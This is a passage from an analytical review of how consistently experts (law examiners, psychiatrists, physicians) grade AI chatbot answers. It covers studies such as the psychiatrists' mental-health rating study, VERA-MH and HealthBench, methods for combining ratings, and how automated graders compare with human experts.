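The Thai examiners face the same kind of problem as two physicians grading an answer to a question with a missing fact. Both groups can see the gap but have to decide for themselves how much it matters. A more specific criterion could help in either field.

Lawyers also disagree because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. When physicians disagree about a diagnosis, a test result or the patient's recovery may later show who was right. But a law exam question normally includes every relevant fact, so no further information would settle which conclusion is right.

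Graders who favor different defensible answers can still agree on a grade if they grade the argument. In *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) studied 79 answers to one contracts question and found that essays arguing both sides of an issue tended to get high grades. Two professors who would decide the case differently can both reward such an essay, much as two physicians who would treat a patient differently can both accept an answer that explains the uncertainty.

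None of these legal studies measured how much graders disagree because an answer gives a defensible alternative to the model solution. Nagl points out that the Thai examiners disagreed about the same answer, not about an alternative solution by the candidate. To measure the effect, researchers would have to write answers of equal quality that reach opposite conclusions, and check whether graders disagree more on those than on answers that follow the model solution.

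The law also permits some disagreement that medicine would treat as a mistake. In Germany, each examiner sets their own standard for a task and must apply it equally to every script. Courts protect defensible solutions but largely leave it to the examiner to judge how persuasive the argument is. Two examiners can therefore give the same script different grades without either breaking the rules, and a benchmark that treats the majority's grade as correct would count the other grade as an error.

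## Why mental health clinicians disagree

On HealthBench, physicians' general strictness explained very little of their disagreement, but in the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists differed in the same direction across hundreds of chatbot replies. The researchers conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical outlook, and that neither more training nor averaging can therefore remove the differences. Their evidence is convincing for one of the eight scales the psychiatrists used and much weaker for the other seven.

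### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote messages from invented users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user with a drinking problem mentions only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while another admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies.

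After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight scales, without knowing which model had written it. Each then explained in a 45- to 60-minute interview how they had made their judgments. The table shows each psychiatrist's average rating and the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating.

| Scale | ICC, one psychiatrist | A's average | B's average | C's average |
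|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

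The researchers follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and a single psychiatrist's ratings fall below that on every scale. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICC to between 0.223 and 0.556, depending on the scale. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero on four scales and lowest for boundaries, at −0.203.

The disagreement looks milder when measured in points on the five-point rating scale. The researchers calculated how far, on average, the three ratings of a reply lay from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the average deviation is 0.44. If they give 3, 4 and 5, it is 0.67. Across the whole study, it was about 0.52.

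The deviation was largest for replies to users with hallucinations (0.602), suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues find this paradoxical because the safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD. The gap of 0.137 between those two topics is statistically significant but small. One psychiatrist could produce a gap that size by moving one point away from an otherwise unanimous rating on two or three of the eight scales. The comparison is also more likely to look significant by chance because ADHD had the lowest deviation of the ten topics.

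### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient toward safe replies with limited therapeutic value. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat. Psychiatrist C wanted replies to suit the user's culture and circumstances, and to be clear about the limits of an AI.

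C's boundaries ratings fit this account well. C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, and explained that a reply earned a high rating only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they can turn to. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and C applied the stricter one too consistently for carelessness to explain the difference in their ratings.

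Jafari and colleagues also report that when A rated a reply 4 on boundaries, C rated it 2 in 96% of cases. This adds almost no information, because C gave 92% of all replies a 2.

The outlooks explain the harm ratings less well. C saw the least harm, with averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the harm scales. In the researchers' printed rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The researchers read the scales backward, writing that C rated harm highest and concluding that C found the replies both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other two did.

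C is unlikely to have used the scales the wrong way around. The rating screen displayed the full descriptions, and a reversed scale would mean that C considered most replies close to lethal. In the interview, C said the harm was often a missed opportunity to direct someone to appropriate help.

When the harm scale is read in the correct direction, B, who put engagement first, reported the most harm, and A, who put safety first, was in the middle. B may have counted driving a user away as harm, so B's outlook could still explain the ratings. But if the clinicians' outlooks can explain either result after the fact, the harm ratings are weak evidence that outlook explains the disagreement. C was also stricter on the six scales that don't measure harm than the overall averages suggest, averaging 3.27 on them, compared with 4.14 for A and 3.70 for B.

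### How much of the disagreement is principled

The study has only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from personal grading habits. C may have rated empathy low because of a clinical philosophy, or may just grade empathy harshly. The interviews came after the ratings and were partly meant to explain them, which gave the psychiatrists a chance to find reasons for scores they had already given. A more convincing study would ask a larger group to state their outlooks before rating, then check whether people with the same outlook give similar ratings.

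As on HealthBench, nobody graded the same answer twice, so the study also can't tell lasting differences in standards from inconsistency within one person.

The psychiatrists don't seem to have judged each scale separately either. Severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914 across raters. Empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901 for rater B, but at 0.397 for rater A. B may have formed one general impression of a reply and used it for both scales. If so, B's boundaries rating hardly reflects a considered view of boundaries.

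The ICCs are low partly because the replies were similar in quality, as in the narrowest set of Hufeld's exam scripts. The harm scales are especially prone to this because most ratings were near the safe end. Adding some clearly dangerous replies would have raised the ICCs even if the psychiatrists had disagreed just as much.

*PsychAgent* (2026), which tests an AI counselor, gives a similar explanation for its results. Its two human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.675 overall but only 0.546 on a dimension called perception, where scores bunched near the top.

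The negative alpha for boundaries is also less dramatic than it looks. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. A constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha. Suppose A gives half of a large set of replies a 4 and the other half a 5, while C gives the same halves a 2 and a 3. They rank the replies identically, but their ratings always differ by 2 points, or 4 when squared. Two ratings picked at random from the whole pool have an average squared difference of 2.5, so

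α = 1 − 4 / 2.5 = −0.6.

Constant differences in strictness between the psychiatrists make up about two-thirds of the variation in the boundaries ratings, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and score counts. Without them, the ICC for boundaries would rise from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor, so strictness explains only part of the disagreement. These differences have little effect on comparisons between models, because all three psychiatrists rated every reply and C's strictness lowers every model's score by a similar amount.

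Clinicians' disagreements matter a great deal for deciding whether a reply is acceptable. If half of all psychiatrists insist on a reminder that the user is talking to an AI and half don't, averaging enough of their ratings gives a stable number that hardly any of them would have chosen. So the researchers are right that averaging can't settle the dispute over boundaries, but they haven't shown that the disagreement on the other scales is of the same kind.

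### A tighter rubric for suicide risk

Clinicians agreed much more closely in the study of VERA-MH, the safety benchmark for conversations about suicide. Bentley and colleagues wrote profiles of ten users who differed in their suicide risk and in how openly they talked about it. Three language models took turns playing each user, in a total of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

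Three clinicians then rated each conversation on five questions: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The clinicians worked through the 30-item form, and the most serious problem they marked, rather than their overall impression, determined the rating.

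Krippendorff's alpha among the three clinicians was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, each of which was one question about one conversation. GPT-4o filled in the same form, and its alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

The clinicians used each of the three substantive ratings between 24% and 34% of the time, so lopsided grades did not distort alpha. The form could have inflated agreement because it automatically marked the last four questions "not relevant" if a clinician saw no risk, but alpha barely changed when the researchers removed those ratings.

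When the clinicians disagreed, they often gave opposite verdicts. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". This split made up 27.5% of the 229 disagreeing pairs and affected about 7% of the cases.

The rubric makes these splits likely. On the item about asking about risk, a chatbot follows best practice if it asks at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. If it fails to clarify the risk, the rating is "high potential for harm". The middle rating is only for unnecessary or repeated questions. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Is it all getting too much for you?" One clinician might accept this as a question about suicide, while another might find it too vague. Their disagreement about this one sentence would put their ratings at opposite extremes. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge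 that this may undermine what the rubric measures.

The form can't be credited with the whole improvement over the psychiatrists, because the VERA-MH clinicians also shared an employer, had more training for the task and judged conversations about a single problem. The users' risk ranged from none to immediate danger, and the chatbots' behavior may also have varied more because they ranged from GPT-4o to much newer models. All ten authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, which built the benchmark. A repeat of the study with outside clinicians would be much stronger evidence.

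*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from a different rubric, which has five codes for judging replies to someone at risk. The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, using ratings from an earlier study that had applied the codes. It ranged from 0.64 for whether a reply explicitly recognizes the danger to 0.82 for whether it directs the person to a specific resource. Deciding whether "I'm worried about you" recognizes the danger takes more interpretation than checking whether a reply contains a hotline number.

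### Comfort, perspective and agreement

Two clinicians can agree closely on one quality of a reply and much less on another. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Two raters from a university's professional counseling program independently judged 60 of the replies, recording whether each of nine behaviors was present and, if so, how strong it was.

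The researchers grouped the behaviors into three qualities: soothing, reframing and endorsing. Suppose a user writes that her sister ruined the wedding out of spite. Replying "That sounds painful" soothes the user, "Could she have been overwhelmed?" reframes the event, and "She did it to hurt you" endorses the user's account. The raters' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing.

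Endorsing is probably harder to judge because it can sound like comfort. "You deserved better" could express sympathy or pass judgment on the sister. Endorsing was also the rarest of the three, but that is unlikely to explain the low kappa because the researchers deliberately included replies with both high and low levels of it. The order is tentative because there were only 60 replies and the 95% intervals overlap (0.58 to 0.90 for soothing and 0.04 to 0.64 for endorsing).

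Clinical training still seems to help. When about three laypeople rated each reply, their majority missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked. Two automated graders did well by comparison, with weighted kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 against the trained raters' average for endorsement. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.40, which measures agreement between two individual raters rather than between a grader and an average.

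Developers would want to monitor endorsement. Telling GPT-5.6 to act as a friend increased endorsement, which could strengthen a user's harshest interpretation of events. But the laypeople rated the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies affected the people who had written the posts.

### Disagreement about patients

Clinicians also disagree about patients they have interviewed themselves. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of diagnoses for DSM-5, the fifth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. At 11 academic centers, two clinicians interviewed the same patient at different times in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis.

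Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.61 for ADHD and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. It was −0.03 for nonsuicidal self-injury, a proposed new diagnosis. Kappa also varied between centers that used the same criteria. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston.

Jafari and colleagues argue that if clinicians struggle to agree about a patient they see in person, we shouldn't expect much agreement about an isolated AI reply. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A patient may tell the second clinician something the first never heard, whereas everyone who rates a reply reads the same words. The difficult topics also differ. The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to users with psychosis than about replies to anxious users, but in the field trials, generalized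 anxiety was harder to diagnose reliably than schizophrenia.

The trials also show how disagreement can come from different standards rather than mistakes. Regier and colleagues describe one clinician who finds that a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety disorder, and records all four. Another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms and records only PTSD. They disagree on the other three diagnoses, even if they noticed the same symptoms.

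More structured interviews may reduce this kind of disagreement. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 studies and found an average kappa of 0.69, higher than for most diagnoses in the field trials. The studies covered different patients and disorders, so structure may not explain all of the difference. Xie and colleagues conclude that structure alone may not be enough.

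### What a rubric can fix and what it decides

Psychiatry has tried before to reduce disagreement by defining its terms. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a joint project that found, fifty years ago, that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. Later manuals introduced explicit criteria, although Regier and colleagues warn that criteria can be reliable without being valid.

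A tighter rubric could fix much of what went wrong on the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. The description of a 2 includes both a missing disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. The description of a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't diagnose anything and recommends a therapist fits neither. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation.

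The rubric could instead have contained three yes-or-no questions about whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost perfectly on the first and fairly well on the others. Calibration alone was unlikely to produce that agreement because the rubric had no correct score for such a reply.

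The three questions would still leave open how much a missing disclaimer matters. VERA-MH classifies the omission in advance as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A and C could both apply that rule and give identical ratings, which would raise alpha, even if A still thought the rule too strict and C still thought it too lenient.

Someone has to make such decisions, and Spring Health drew on clinical guidelines and advice from outside clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Consistent ratings under a debatable rule are also more useful to a developer than ratings that depend on which psychiatrist is available. But VERA-MH's alpha of 0.77 shows only that clinicians can apply its rules consistently, not that they would have chosen them.

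An inexpensive test would be to have clinicians complete the form and then record whether they personally consider the conversation safe. If they agree on the form but not in their personal judgments, the agreement comes from the rubric, and the profession is still divided on the question. Outcome data could settle part of the dispute over disclaimers, because A and C may disagree partly about a factual question, whether reminding isolated users that they are talking to an AI leads them to professional help or drives them away.

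## Combining several experts' judgments into one

A developer who wants one reference label per answer has to combine grades that often differ. The method depends largely on the form of the grades. Physicians usually mark criteria as met or not met, so medical studies can take a vote. Law graders award points, which they can average, and some exam authorities settle differences by adjudication. Mental health studies take a vote when clinicians choose categories and average when they rate on a scale.

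### Votes and averages

A majority vote works well if each expert is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If three such physicians are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting does not correct mistakes that most of the experts share.

Voting also needs an odd number of voters to avoid ties. Metwally and McDuff had three medical experts vote on which rubric questions were relevant, but most HealthBench cases have only two physicians. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 5,105 of these cases, in which the physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. They split on 1,258 (25%), which a vote can't label. One physician must be wrong in each split, so the physicians' average accuracy can't exceed 88%, even if every unanimous pair was right.

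Averaging uses more of the information in the ratings than a majority vote does. Ratings of 2, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3.3, while a majority vote would record a 4. The mean's squared error is also never larger than the experts' average squared error. Suppose an exam script deserves 7 points and two examiners give it 3 and 8. Their squared errors are 16 and 1, which average 8.5, while the mean score of 5.5 has a squared error of 2.25. That is lower than the examiners' average error but higher than the error of the examiner who gave 8. A plain mean gives both examiners equal weight, even if one is far more accurate.

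Averaging helps less if the examiners influence each other. German constitutional law doesn't forbid a second examiner from seeing the first one's grade, and Nagl cites evidence that graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen. If the first examiner gives 6 and the second would have given 10 but settles on 8, the mean falls from 8 to 7. The gap between the two grades also shrinks from 4 points to 2, so the examiners appear to agree more closely than they do.

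### How much extra raters add

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the mean of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the three psychiatrists' ratings, pooled across all eight scales, r is 0.269, so

R = (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525.

To find how many raters a target reliability requires, we can solve for k:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

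A target of 0.75 gives k = 8.15, so reaching it would take nine psychiatrists. The table applies both formulas to the psychiatrists and to the 17 law professors who graded the same contracts essays.

| Ratings | One rater | Mean of the panel, as reported | Mean of the panel, by formula | Raters for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, all scales | 0.269 | 0.525 (3 raters) | 0.525 | 9 |
| Psychiatrists, active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 (3 raters) | 0.557 | 8 |
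| Psychiatrists, likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 (3 raters) | 0.365 | 16 |
| Psychiatrists, boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 (3 raters) | 0.222 | 32 |
| Law professors | 0.58 | 0.96 (17 raters) | 0.96 | 3 |

The close match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence that the formula predicts how a larger panel would behave, because for the type of ICC that Jafari and colleagues report, the figure for three raters follows algebraically from the figure for one. Testing the formula would require comparing its prediction with ratings from new psychiatrists.

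The formula assumes that the added raters resemble the current ones and that their errors are independent. The figure of 32 is very uncertain because it relies on these assumptions and extrapolates from three people, one of whom gave almost every reply the same rating. Even setting these problems aside, the 95% interval for the boundaries ICC (0.051 to 0.123) corresponds to a range of 22 to 56 psychiatrists.

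Agreement among HealthBench's physicians, calculated earlier as roughly 0.38, falls between that of the law professors and that of the psychiatrists. At that level, the mean of two physicians' marks has a reliability of about 0.55, and reaching 0.75 would take five physicians per case.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication, in which experts discuss their disagreements, can preserve a correct minority judgment. If only one of three physicians notices a dangerous drug interaction, the other two would outvote that physician, but a discussion may change their minds. This works when the experts can identify the cause of their disagreement, such as a missed fact or a misread criterion. If they have different standards, the most senior or stubborn person may prevail, and the final label will look unanimous.

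Law uses adjudication mainly in high-stakes exams. According to Nagl, the new US bar exam, NextGen, combines independent double grading with adjudication for its written answers. In Germany, if a candidate raises a substantiated objection, the original examiners must reconsider the grade, and no other body may do it for them.

OpenAI used adjudication for *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark of clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT that it released in April 2026. For each case, three or more physicians wrote a rubric and repeatedly adjudicated it over three phases. Adjudicating rubrics takes much less work than adjudicating grades, because the physicians settle each case only once.

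Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. About a third of the cases come from physicians deliberately trying to expose weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

Physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate the statistical error of a score on these 525 cases at about 2.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the product's 15-point lead over the physicians, but it could more easily explain the model's 4.4-point lead on its own.

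It's harder to say whether the product gave better medical advice. The benchmark has 1,135 criteria, or about two per case, so each rubric covers only a few qualities of an answer. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. They cite large studies in which real care followed guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. They suspect that physicians defer to documents when they grade answers rather than treat patients.

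Adjudication could strengthen this tendency, because a guideline is the easiest thing for three physicians to agree on. A model that follows guidelines closely would then outscore a physician who departs from them for good reason. But some physicians depart from guidelines because their knowledge is out of date, and in those cases the model's higher score would be justified.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another comparison. Physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated them against answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. This result makes it less likely that the models' lead comes only from the rubrics. However, OpenAI ran this comparison too, and its announcement gives no figure for how much the panel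 members agreed with each other.

### Selecting for difficulty

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's pre-launch tests, physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The first figure is a share of acceptable responses and the second is a share of rubric points, but the choice of cases probably also explains part of the gap.

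For example, suppose a model scores 80 on ordinary questions and 30 on hard ones, and 10% of real questions are hard. Its average on real questions is 75. If 35% of a benchmark's questions are hard, the model's average falls to 62.5, although the model itself is the same.

HealthBench Professional selected cases that were hard for OpenAI's frontier models at the time. This probably lowers those models' scores more than those of physicians or rival models, because OpenAI's models will have got some of the selected cases wrong by bad luck. If so, the product's measured lead over the physicians understates its real lead, and a rival that scores close to GPT-5.4 may look better by comparison than it is.

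Difficult cases are useful because they still separate strong models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, kept HealthBench Professional but dropped the original HealthBench because it distinguished too little between current models. The mix of specialties also affects the overall score: among ten leading models, the median was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynecology but 49.4 in psychiatry.

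### Keeping only the criteria that experts endorse

Developers can also drop any criterion that too few experts support. OpenAI did this for HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only the HealthBench criteria that at least two physicians validated. The table shows OpenAI's results for four models on the full benchmark, a version with harder conversations, and the consensus version.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
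|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-5 thinking leads GPT-4o by 35 points on the full benchmark and 46 on the hard version, but by only 7 on the consensus version, where a smaller version of GPT-5 thinking scores higher than the full model. The consensus criteria probably cover mostly basic duties, such as sending a user with warning signs to emergency care. A low score on them is therefore alarming, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model can handle harder medical problems.

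Requiring at least two of three physicians to endorse each criterion tends to remove specialist knowledge. A criterion that 90% of physicians would endorse will pass 97% of the time. If only 30% know about a rare drug interaction, a criterion about it will pass 22% of the time, even if it is the most important point in the case. An exception for criteria backed by a specialist and a good source would reduce this loss.

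Graders can still disagree when they apply criteria that experts have endorsed. The 22.5% split rate that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed comes entirely from HealthBench's consensus criteria. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the criteria for 200 cases from the consensus version and kept only the criteria with a clear, clinically meaningful line between pass and fail, which left eight cases with no criteria.

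### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the grades alone, without an answer key. For pass-or-fail marks, it works as follows:

1. Give each answer a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Use these labels to estimate how often each rater passes acceptable answers and fails unacceptable ones.
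3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is acceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three clinicians mark 350 chatbot replies, of which 250 are acceptable. Clinician A passes 90% of the acceptable replies and fails 80% of the unacceptable ones. B and C each pass 80% of the acceptable replies but fail only 50% of the unacceptable ones. The method receives only their marks, not these rates.

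If the marks match the rates exactly, A alone fails 36 replies that B and C both pass. The majority vote passes these replies, and after one round the method still gives them an 82% chance of being acceptable. But A and B both fail 45 replies, as do A and C, while B and C both fail only 35. This pattern suggests that A is better at spotting bad replies, and with further rounds the estimates approach the true rates. Of the replies that A alone fails, the expected numbers are then

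acceptable: 250 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16

unacceptable: 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20.

The chance that such a reply is acceptable is 16/36, or 44%, so the method marks it unacceptable. Across all 350 replies, the method catches 80 of the 100 unacceptable ones, compared with 65 for the majority vote, but it also wrongly rejects 25 acceptable replies, compared with 18 for the majority vote.

The method assumes that every answer has one correct label, that raters make errors independently, and that each rater is equally accurate on easy and hard answers. GLAD, an alternative described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), estimates each item's difficulty but gives each rater a single ability score, so it can't represent a rater who is good at recognizing safe replies but bad at catching dangerous ones.

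Two raters don't provide enough information for this method. Their marks yield three independent numbers (the shares of answers that both passed, both failed, and only the first passed), but there are five unknowns: the share of acceptable answers and two rates for each rater. Three raters yield seven numbers for seven unknowns. With only two, known labels can supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates for two language models. Without such labels, the method is poorly suited to HealthBench's many pairs of physicians.

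Small samples are another problem, especially with rating scales. On a five-point scale, the method has to estimate 25 probabilities for each rater, one for each combination of true and given rating. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested the method on 30 random panels of five language models that graded news summaries, chat replies and translations. With 50 items, its results matched human ratings less closely than a plain average did on all three tasks, but with 200 items they matched as closely or slightly more closely.

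Ahn's method uses only five numbers per rater on such a scale and scored highest on average at every sample size. With 50 items, however, its rank correlation with the human ratings exceeded that of a plain average by at most 0.008. Many expert panels grade similarly small samples, like the 45 answers in Legal Research Bench, so a plain vote or average is usually the sensible choice. The more complex methods have fewer numbers to estimate when the marks are pass-or-fail, but nobody has shown that these methods improve expert labels in these fields.

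Assuming that each item has one correct label causes the most problems in mental health. If two psychiatrists accept replies without a disclaimer and a third rejects them, the method will tend to score the third as inaccurate, because it treats a stricter standard the same way as a mistake.

### Compromise or erasure

Averaging avoids treating any expert as inaccurate, but the result may match nobody's standard. The three psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which combine to 3.16. A developer can't learn from that number whether a reply should remind users that they are talking to an AI, as psychiatrist C required and psychiatrist A didn't. A mean from 32 psychiatrists might be reliable, but it could still fall between the ratings of those who require the reminder and those who don't.

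Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that averaging erases legitimate clinical views, and warn that models trained on such averages may behave in therapeutically incoherent ways. The warning is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it.

Averaging gives every expert the same influence and stops one person's habits from deciding the result. This is especially valuable in law exams, where two examiners may lawfully apply different standards and candidates have no control over who grades them. Averaging the two grades makes the result depend less on luck.

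But how fair the compromise is depends on who is on the panel. A panel of two psychiatrists like A and one like C would average 3.26 on boundaries, while a panel of one like A and two like C would average 2.69. Nobody has surveyed psychiatrists to find out which mix represents the profession.

I think averaging experts' judgments is right when they are estimating the same thing with some error, as when two examiners judge how well a candidate argued. When experts apply different rules, it is better to choose one rule openly and grade against it, or to report the result under each rule.

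### Keeping the full spread of grades

To report a result under each rule, a developer has to keep the individual grades. The developer could then report that a reply satisfies A and B but not C, instead of giving a mean of 3.16. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by researchers who argue that evaluators should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. Most of this work is on subjective tasks such as labeling toxic comments.

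The spread of ratings also shows where a product is contentious. The psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's handling of boundaries, where their ratings were on average 0.921 points from the mean, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest. Publishing only the average would hide this disagreement, but a developer who saw it could read the replies and decide whether to change how the model describes its role.

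However, small panels give a poor picture of the spread of expert opinion. If half of all clinicians would pass a reply, three clinicians picked at random will still be unanimous 25% of the time, and two picked at random will agree 50% of the time. The spread also includes careless mistakes as well as considered views.

Simulated labels are a weak substitute for labels from more experts. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulated nine dermatologists' labels for each skin image, using a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another. It then kept the share of labels for each diagnosis instead of a single consensus. But the labels for all images with the same consensus diagnosis were generated from the same probabilities, so the simulation can't show that one of those images is more ambiguous than the others.

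Evaluators need a single number to rank models on a benchmark, so they must combine the experts' grades. They can also publish the individual grades, which takes little extra work once the grading is done. HealthBench made each physician's grades public, so Borgohain and Mariathas could study the disagreement among physicians, and Kaul and Khurshid could count the cases that a majority vote can't settle.

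## How closely automated graders match experts

An automated grader's agreement with experts means little unless we know how well the experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.6 between grader and experts is about as good as anyone could expect if the experts reach 0.6 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.9. In most of the studies below, the grader agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, or slightly better. However, researchers often compare the grader with the combined judgment of several experts, but compare the experts with one another only in pairs, which usually makes high agreement easier for the grader to reach.

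### What a grader receives and returns

Chen and colleagues have published the full prompt for LexRubric's grader, the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The model receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false, but doesn't calculate the score. The prompt requires a verdict of false if the text is too general or if finding a match takes several steps of inference. When a criterion describes a fault, true means the answer has the fault.

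A grader has more to decide when it has no criteria written for the case. In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues give the grader a conversation and almost 5,000 words of general definitions covering 39 behaviors. The grader scores each behavior from 1 to 10, with reasons and quoted passages.

A reference answer can also guide the grader. For BenGER, Nagl and colleagues give the grader the facts of the case, the student's solution and a model solution, and ask it to award up to 100 points on general criteria, including 20 for correct results. They also instruct it to credit defensible alternatives and not to penalize the same mistake twice. The instruction about alternatives doesn't seem to have been enough, since Nagl reports that this grader and the human reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the model solution.

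*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a grading scheme and a sample solution help language models grade German exam answers. Each of 27 models graded answers from 0 to 18, given the case and the student's text either alone or with the scheme, the sample solution, or both. The paper measured agreement with human grades using a weighted kappa in which a gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of two. GPT-5 came closest to the human grades when it had both documents, and the scheme helped more than the sample solution.

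| Exam | Neither document | Both documents | Between human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public law, 16 scripts | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Criminal law, 71 scripts | 0.31 | 0.60 | Not measured |

The 0.91 is probably partly luck, because it comes from 16 scripts and is the best result among 27 models and four conditions. Nagl points out that the same documents lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a newer model. The improvement is still large, and the US exam study by Cope and colleagues also found one. GPT-5's correlation with the professor's grades was 0.66 to 0.80 without the rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with it.

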